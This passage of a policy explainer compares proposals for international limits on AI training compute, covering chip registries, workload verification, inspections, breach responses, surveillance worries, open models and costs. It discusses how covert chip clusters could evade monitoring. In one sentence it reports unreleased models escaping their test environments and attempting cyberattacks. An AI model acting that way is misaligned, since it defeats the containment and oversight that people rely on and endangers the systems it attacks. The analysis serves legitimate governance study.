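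The same summary puts the initial cost of verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with another 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one to two years, which is more optimistic than Baker and colleagues' view.

### What each plan still allows

| Activity | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, in monitored facilities if the cluster is large | Allowed, including for business |
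| Training new frontier models | Banned, possibly for decades | Paused at first, then allowed up to a rising ceiling |
| Training small models | Free below 10^22 FLOP | No licence needed for ordinary phones and laptops |
| Open models | Existing ones remain usable, but further training is limited | Existing ones remain usable; large companies may not train new ones after 2030 |
| Research on better methods | Banned where it advances general AI | Slowed, but with findings open to the public |
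| Specialised AI, such as self-driving cars | Possible exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed within the common rules |

The plans also have different verification requirements. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If they located that share of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, about 300,000 would remain hidden. If each matched an H100 and one owner controlled them all, they could perform 10^24 operations in less than two and a half hours at 40% utilisation. MIRI's draft could not work with that many chips hidden.

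Plan A can tolerate a small hidden share of chips because the monitored projects keep advancing. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would fall behind them, and Alexander reports an estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario deliberately favours progress from extra chips over better algorithms, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a million chips. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modelling of covert projects a best guess and says the team's intuitions about it differed. If a single efficient algorithm were leaked or discovered in secret, the project could need far less time than estimated.

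Critics raised this problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One commenter wanted to bar researchers from publishing advances in learning algorithms and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know of any very efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. Open publication shows everyone how close the danger is but also gives them the method. Neither arrangement would still work once a few hundred chips were enough for a dangerous model.

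The plans also differ on how long a halt should last. Alexander argues that a long halt would probably collapse before anyone had made use of it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and end it early if they can. One of Plan A's own authors, answering a critic, said that the longer pause, which the scenario calls Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

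The historical record supports Alexander's worry about collapse, but it is weaker support for resuming training, because an agreement that allows growth can also collapse, and the race would then restart from a higher level. Plan A's solution depends on the rival-held switch, which no chip yet contains.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, uses the dispute as a warning for AI agreements. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, and each visit would also have been a chance to spy. Other disagreements remained, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty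 the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

No seismologist had calculated either number, three inspections a year or seven. If, hypothetically, 50 ambiguous tremors occurred each year and one was a secret test, inspecting three at random would have a 6% chance of catching it, and inspecting seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would choose better than at random, but the difference between three and seven mainly reflected how much doubt each government could accept.

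Negotiators of a compute agreement would have to settle how large a secret run the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that opponents of an agreement can always point to some remaining way to cheat. In the test-ban debate, they pointed to "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cave. The method was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and secrecy, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of a compute agreement could easily use distributed training, which nobody has publicly shown at frontier scale, in the same way.

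Inspections are also hard to agree on because of what they reveal. Daley summarises an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to see that its rival is complying, but the same access can show it where to attack in a later war. For some weapons, any access broad enough to verify compliance would leave the inspected state less safe than it would be without an agreement.

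Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the severity of the problem depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish forbidden from permitted uses of a technology, and how closely the technology is integrated into civilian life. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed.

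Data centres fall between these cases. A frontier cluster is almost as visible as a missile silo, but the same chips may serve customers, a laboratory's research and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support military work.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, and rivalry over it as a contest for chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a treaty that would count "AI systems", but a weaker one to limits on training compute, because chips are among the few parts of that contest that inspectors can count.

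Earlier treaties show that rivals will accept intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet successor states carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, and that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. But they note that these precedents don't show that inspections would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but four more states still acquired the bomb, and under MIRI's draft even one such failure would count as a catastrophe.

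### Declared runs and narrow signals

Daley applies these lessons to a much more modest agreement than either plan. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about every training run above a set amount of compute, but would otherwise be free to train what they liked. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site if the two did not match.

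Declaring training runs would give each state warning of the other's progress, so neither would have to fear that its rival was secretly months ahead, and both could continue training. An undeclared run would be a breach even if the model turned out to be harmless, so inspectors would not need to judge its capabilities.

Even under this agreement, fear of spying and demands for access could reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. The other side's politicians use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes the problem worse, because software that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records later, with better software. Better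 monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The usual way to protect the inspected party's secrets is managed access, an inspection under agreed limits. An operator might cover its screens, or let inspectors choose any rack but see only the serial numbers. Daley wants to build such limits into the equipment, a requirement he calls "filterability". Under this requirement, the system should separate whether the state is complying from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what information inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

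Some designs for workload verification already aim to limit how much information the checks reveal. Each pass-or-fail result from Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster would carry at most one bit, so 3,200 random checks would release no more than 400 bytes. That is far too little to steal a model, since the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes.

The number and timing of the records might still show when a laboratory starts a new project, and gaps might show how often its chips fail. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases, this information could give a fair picture of a national programme. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven for a whole agreement with a hostile state.

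Governments could test verification methods before they negotiate a limit. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy changes now could reduce the costs and security worries of a later agreement. Twenty years is too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps run separately in each country at first, to establish what each device detects and what information it leaks. Such tests would commit neither side to a limit, and they would make it harder for opponents to keep inventing new technical objections.

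### When the leader gains and when the laggard does

Verification can show that both sides are keeping an agreement, but it can't give them a reason to make one. Daley thinks both sides gain from warning each other if any lead is likely to be temporary. If a lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the trailing state would welcome an agreement, but the leading state would have good reason to refuse.

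A simple model with invented values shows what this depends on. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country and losing it is worth 0. An uncontrolled race also has some probability r of ending in a catastrophe worth −100 to both. An agreement removes this risk. It can either produce a tie, worth 50 to each side, or freeze the current order, which the laggard values no more than losing. If the leader's chance of winning a race without a catastrophe is p, then:

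leader accepts a tie if r > (p − 0.5) ÷ (1 + p)

laggard accepts second place if r > (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

| Leader's chance of winning | Risk above which the leader accepts a tie | Risk above which the laggard accepts second place |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 29% |
| 80% | 17% | 17% |
| 95% | 23% | 5% |

A leader with a narrow lead accepts a tie even when the risk of catastrophe is fairly low, but a laggard who is close behind refuses a limit that would keep it in second place. As the lead grows, the leader becomes harder to persuade and the laggard easier. The results also depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If it had a payoff of −1,000, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would accept a tie at any risk above about 3%. Scher and colleagues, who have human extinction in mind, argue that even a 10% risk should persuade every government. Their argument depends more on whether governments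 believe in the danger than on who is ahead.

Alexander expects China to accept Plan A because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. This fits the model, as does the harder question of why the United States would offer one. Plan A answers that question by assuming an unusually wise America. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gave the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

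In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slowing frontier development after unreleased models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also proposed embedded evaluators. A slowdown among American companies would be easier to arrange than a treaty, but MIRI estimates that they could stop for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

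Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in Lawfare, that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Withholding chips is one way to put pressure on China. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could double the gap in computing power, which suggests that the pressure could be considerable. In the model above, cutting China's chance of winning from 40% to 20% lowers the risk at which it would accept second place from 29% to 17%, but raises the risk at which the United States would accept a tie from 6% to 17%. If the threat works too well, Washington could have little reason to offer the deal it was meant to secure. China could also weaken the threat by making more of its own chips.

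The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that any such bargain would be fair. It argues that China has often taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid the obligations, whereas the United States enforces treaties as law. On this view, limits on AI would slow American companies more than Chinese ones. The history of trade agreements is a good reason not to rely on promises, and neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A relies on them. But the objection still has some force even with inspections, because a secret Chinese state project would have much less to fear from courts, journalists and whistleblowers than an American company that cheated.

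### After a breach

An agreement also has to deter cheating by setting consequences for states that inspectors catch. Under MIRI's draft, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The other members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Daley suggests milder first steps, such as extra inspections or suspending reciprocal market access, and wants both sides to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach.

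Sanctions take months or years, but a country with a million H100s on one site could leave the agreement openly and finish a large training run within days, before its rivals had agreed on a response. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their findings come too late to serve as a warning. So he wants chips to report during training, along with a fast procedure for challenges.

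Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version of their plan that would deal with this problem. If governments destroyed existing AI chips and shut down the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers rejected this version to keep today's AI services running, and instead rely on monitoring and the will to enforce the rules. Gathering the chips in declared facilities would at least make them easier for others to disable.

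Plan A's halt function could be fast enough, but it would give each government power over the other's economy. Either could stop the other's hospitals and banks from using AI during an unrelated dispute. If both had this power, fear of retaliation might deter them from using it, much as it does with nuclear weapons. That would work only if neither side could secretly disable the halt function in its own chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements between equals normally limit what each side may do to the other, whereas Plan A seems to give the two powers a better-informed way to use force.

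A secret violation would be harder to handle than an open one. If the United States found signs of a hidden Chinese cluster, it would have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to act on. Even if it acted, no plausible sanction would outweigh a permanent lead in AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might then have to choose between letting a secret project continue and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

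## Disputes over cost, surveillance and concentrated power

Some critics would oppose the system even if every chip reported its location accurately and every workload check worked, because of what governments could do with it. They fear it would spread to ordinary computers, give too much power to whoever ran it, end the release of open models and slow down the countries that adopted it.

### From chip registers to laptops

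The technology writer Ramez Naam objected to the surveillance in Plan A after it appeared in July 2026. He listed the plan's restrictions and wrote that they "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and guard Americans against unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan's authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but he calls their proposals "a recipe for authoritarianism". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him at length.

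Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the way proposed for AI chips. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and admit inspectors, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. Alexander admits that the rules are a nuisance and sometimes contribute to shortages. He expects similar rules to make the chip industry one of the most annoying in America to work in but to have little effect on anybody else.

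For today's hardware, the comparison if anything overstates how intrusive chip rules would be. The medicine database records sales to individual patients, while a chip registry would mostly record companies, and only a few of them, because a handful of firms make and own most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that at most 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while the United States alone has tens of thousands of pharmacies.

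The comparison is less reassuring at lower thresholds, because small data centres far outnumber large ones. At MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, which draw only about 22 kilowatts, the register would probably include university departments and small start-ups.

Chips, unlike medicines, get more powerful every year. According to Alexander, the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls by 30% a year. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the same computing power would cost $3,000, the price of a good gaming computer, around 2039. If the regulator kept the limit at that level, it would then have to register households that own such computers.

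Raising the limit would be risky, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. If this amount falls threefold a year while chips get 30% cheaper, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $1,000 in about eight years. Neither trend is certain to last, but a regime meant to work for decades has to allow for both continuing.

Alexander replies that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. If consumer hardware production were on course to double, which he expects in the mid-2030s at current growth, governments could make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. They could also cap the number of unmodified chips and let manufacturers trade permits. This would avoid monitoring individual owners. However, making chips unable to train models would still restrict ordinary computing, and limiting the number of devices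 would not help if a single device became powerful enough.

His own account of drug policy also contains a warning, since he notes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, street searches and cartels. American law controls cocaine and Xanax under the same statute, but enforcement is far harsher where there is a large illegal market. Export controls have already created a smuggling market in chips. A duty to report training gives owners little reason to hide their chips, but a ban lasting decades would give them a strong one, and searches for hidden chips could then become much more intrusive.

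Naam's constitutional argument is strongest against measures that go beyond hardware, such as MIRI's proposals to ban some research and inspect training code. Counting chips in a warehouse doesn't restrict anyone's speech. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an essay critical of AI regulation, concedes that hardware restrictions are "by far the most feasible without severe overruling of constitutional authority". It objects mainly to the surveillance of engineers and researchers that would be needed to control software and publications.

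### Who could misuse a power to halt

Events in the United States in June 2026 showed how a government might use power over AI models. President Trump signed an executive order creating a nominally voluntary testing programme. The administration then withdrew public access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies, apparently at the government's request.

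Dean Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this was compulsory licensing in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials themselves. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball had joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his employer had a direct interest in the dispute. He says the essay does not represent the company's views, and the lack of a public standard is a problem regardless of the company's interest.

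The government later allowed Fable back after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. It had used a power over the release of finished models, but a body that licensed training could stop a model before anybody knew whether the fears about it were justified, which would make an abuse harder to expose. A president could hold up the licence of a company that had criticised him, or officials could reserve the best models for their own agencies. Ball thinks bad outcomes are "much likelier if only an extremely narrow subset of actors have access", because those actors would probably be already powerful, and would include the federal government.

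Supporters of controls reply that power could also become concentrated without controls. The Institute for Progress warns in its August 2026 report that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. The company might then gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. The Institute calls these risks speculative. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of the critics' distrust of governments but says the critics overlook how much superintelligence itself could concentrate power.

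Buterin also writes that under Plan A, between two and five actors could shut down computing everywhere, including their own. He considers this much better than a pause button that lets a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. The distinction is useful because officials are less likely to abuse a power that also hurts them. But this deterrent would do more to keep governments from attacking each other than to stop a government from bullying a company at home.

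A fixed rule gives officials less opportunity for that kind of favouritism. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that a count of FLOPs can apply equally to every company, whereas a licensing agency would be tempted into double standards that help established firms against start-ups. But even a rule applied equally can protect established firms. MIRI's training ban would let companies with a frontier model keep running it but stop newcomers from training a rival. Reporting laws raise a smaller problem. Their compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, though the revenue tests in California and New York reduce this burden.

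*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see all computing but gives no procedure for deciding what to do with that knowledge. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but that even the loose version would be a significant improvement on the present situation. This reply leaves the objection largely unanswered. Better monitoring would not tell a company the grounds on which a government could halt its chips or give it an independent body to appeal to, and both would be needed to prevent abuse.

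### Open models under a strict regime

Once a developer has published a model's parameters, or weights, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it. If a government allows a release only when the developer can maintain safeguards, as the United States did with Fable, a highly capable open model can't meet the condition.

A reporting threshold alone does not have this effect, and the EU's law still lets developers publish large open models. Plan A goes much further by banning new open models from large companies after 2030, which Alexander calls "a genuine cost to freedom".

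He suggests there may be little left to ban. The most recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a frontier model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give it away. This is plausible for the largest models but less convincing for smaller ones, which companies could still afford to publish and many users would find good enough.

Michael Frank of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, explains in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that open models support start-ups, business use, security research and competition. A model that customers can use only through its provider is an imperfect substitute, because the provider can raise its price, change it or close a customer's account. Restricting open models would also hurt Chinese companies, which train most of today's open models, and countries without a frontier developer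 of their own.

Ending open releases would also have a political drawback. It would make the fear of concentrated power more justified, because outsiders would have fewer capable models to study and fewer alternatives to licensed companies. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* describes a coalition that values openness partly as protection against a few companies controlling AI. More than 1,800 researchers, technologists and policymakers signed a letter supporting that view.

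The case for restrictions is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht predicts that, without intervention, open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today. He adds that many people find the likely government responses almost as appalling. In July 2026, Alexander expected open models to match Fable and Anthropic's Mythos within six to twelve months.

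A ban on publishing models would have little effect if only the United States adopted it, because anyone could still download a Chinese model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers publish models whose risks society can manage, and governments set safety thresholds, watch for misuse and invest in defences. If a threshold proved too generous, regulators could not correct it for models already released, so they would have reason to set it cautiously.

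### Money, delay and the race with China

No regulator appears to have published an estimate of what a full system of chip registration and audits would cost companies, and the available figures are informal.

| Cost | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audit | Under 0.10% of revenue | Ball's average for financial audits of public companies |
| Safety regulation | At most 1–2% of training costs | Alexander, in another essay |
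| Registering and inspecting chips | "A few percent" on chip prices | A guess by Alexander |

Ball gives the audit figure in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026. He had OpenAI's coding tool Codex derive it from official data, then checked it against search results. AI auditors do not yet have established standards, as financial auditors do, so early AI audits could cost a larger share of revenue. At 0.10%, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million a year.

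The figure of 1–2% comes from the summary of Alexander's argument in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. For a $500 million training run, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, it would mean $5–10 million. If registration raised chip prices by 5%, the usual fall in prices would cancel the increase in about seven weeks. The cost of visibility would be a serious obstacle to frontier companies only if these estimates were far too low.

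Delay could cost much more. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball explains that developers recover a large part of their training costs in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 26 weeks with steady weekly revenue, a developer whose model the government holds back for four weeks would lose about 15% of that revenue, assuming competitors keep to their schedule. Ball also warns that companies are building data centres for customers around the world and could not pay for them if the government allowed only a hundred firms to use the best models. This is a strong argument against slow or unpredictable approval, but a registry or an annual audit would not delay a model's release.

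The competitiveness argument against domestic limits is that they give the lead to developers in other countries, above all China. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States could enforce such limits today by threatening legal action, but that American companies might then fall behind Chinese ones. It estimates the American lead at about eight months, so a year-long pause by the United States alone would more than erase it.

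Alexander replies that the United States, with about ten times as much computing power as China, can afford safety rules that add 1–2% to its costs. He estimates that export policy matters far more, because it could put the American advantage anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times. He accuses some critics of inconsistency for opposing safety rules in the name of competition while supporting chip sales to China. His argument is a good defence of reporting and audits, but it doesn't support a unilateral cap, which deliberately slows the leading developers.

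The Institute for Progress hopes to make caution easier by first extending the American lead. It estimates that tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them could raise the American advantage in computing power from 10 times to well over 100 times. If the United States also stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, the lead might grow to more than two years in the best case. Rhodium projects a much smaller advantage in computing power, of no more than 17 times, though its strict scenario mainly covers smuggling, rentals and chip sales. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress argued in another report that existing federal powers could double the lead by the end of 2027.

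### Three positions on what to do now

| Position | What supporters want now | What the position assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | An agreement with China that restricts training | Superintelligence may come soon and be hard to make safe |
| Preparation without limits | A chip registry, better verification and more information | Governments will still have time to act when the risks are clearer |
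| Opposition to limits | Stronger defences and, for some, private audits | Society can adapt to more capable AI as it spreads |

Alexander presents Plan A as a minimum standard in *Introducing Plan A*, arguing that anyone who wants to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules to compete with China, should be able to explain how their plan would end and why that would be better. Nate Soares of MIRI would go further and shut down frontier development completely. He doubts Plan A because he expects people working with AI systems on AI safety to settle on wrong answers.

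Economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what researchers could have learned about making Mythos safe if they had paused in 2023, years before it existed. He would not give new institutions so much power without a very clear idea of the danger and the solution. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replies that the plan would let AI reach the level of top human experts before the long pause, so researchers would have advanced systems to study. His reply is fair for Plan A but doesn't apply to MIRI's draft, which would stop new frontier training much earlier.

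The case for binding limits depends on a forecast of how AI will develop. Mowshowitz believes superintelligence is probably close and says that anyone who doubts this should oppose Plan A. Buterin doesn't know which forecast is right and is reluctant to accept the downsides of a pause if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

The Institute for Progress tries to find policies that make sense under either forecast. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the Institute's report, set five criteria for anything the government does in the near term. A measure should:

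- apply only to AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- be cheap, or useful for other reasons, even if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Their 23 recommendations range from defences against cyberattacks and pandemics to a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but include no cap on training and no licence. For compute governance, BIS would use chip makers' sales information to build a registry, Congress would pass the Chip Security Act, and American officials would start discussing verification methods with China.

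Six of the recommendations concern verification. A consortium of government and industry would lend researchers expensive AI servers, build a pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders can verify, and hold a contest on small clusters. Teams would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. Intelligence agencies would meanwhile improve their monitoring of foreign data centres, in case governments need an agreement before the equipment is ready.

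The Institute argues that without such work, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", since governments would have only crude tools such as mass inspections and data-centre shutdowns. It also fears a public backlash. Fourteen states were considering moratoria on data centres in August, and New York had paused permits for the largest ones. A moratorium would block new computing power for medicine and business as well as for risky research.

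Preparation is easier to defend than a cap, but a registry and working verification equipment would make later limits much easier to impose. Supporters of limits would see that as a benefit, and opponents as a danger. Whether the measures meet the criterion on misuse depends partly on future governments. Ball expressed a similar fear in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying his big concern is that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic".

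The most developed case against limits comes from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more of these features it has: it acts on predicted harm, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal democratic procedures. They argue that such measures need a stronger justification. A cap on training would have the first two features, and the third as well if a president imposed it by decree.

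The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly and worked, to some extent, because the weapons need enriched uranium. It argues that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and that rivals can match frontier models within months. The essay warns that efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading would be "more onerous and less effective" than stronger defences across society.

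Advanced chips are a better bottleneck than this argument suggests, at least for the first company to train a model at a new level, which needs tens of thousands of them. The argument applies much more strongly to later companies, which need fewer chips each year and can copy published models. It therefore counts more against a permanent cap than against measures meant to give early warning or buy time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call chip export controls "a modest intervention".

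Ball also opposes government safety standards for now, because he thinks "the odds are high that any such effort would worsen safety and security practices". But he sees it as a serious weakness of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that nobody checks whether developers follow their published safety plans. He wants private auditors under public oversight, as in finance. Naam favours outside audits too. Both would therefore accept some checks on companies' claims, though neither has endorsed chip inspections. They disagree with supporters of limits about whether anyone should be able to stop a training run.

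Buterin proposes that the two camps agree now on events that would show who was right, such as unemployment above 25% or a far worse pandemic, and take a slowdown seriously if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would keep it, since people have already ignored several supposed AI warning signs. The Institute for Progress would have CAISI write thresholds into guidelines, which would at least make a specific body responsible for setting them. A government that began counting chips or testing verification equipment only after the trigger occurred would probably be too late to use either.
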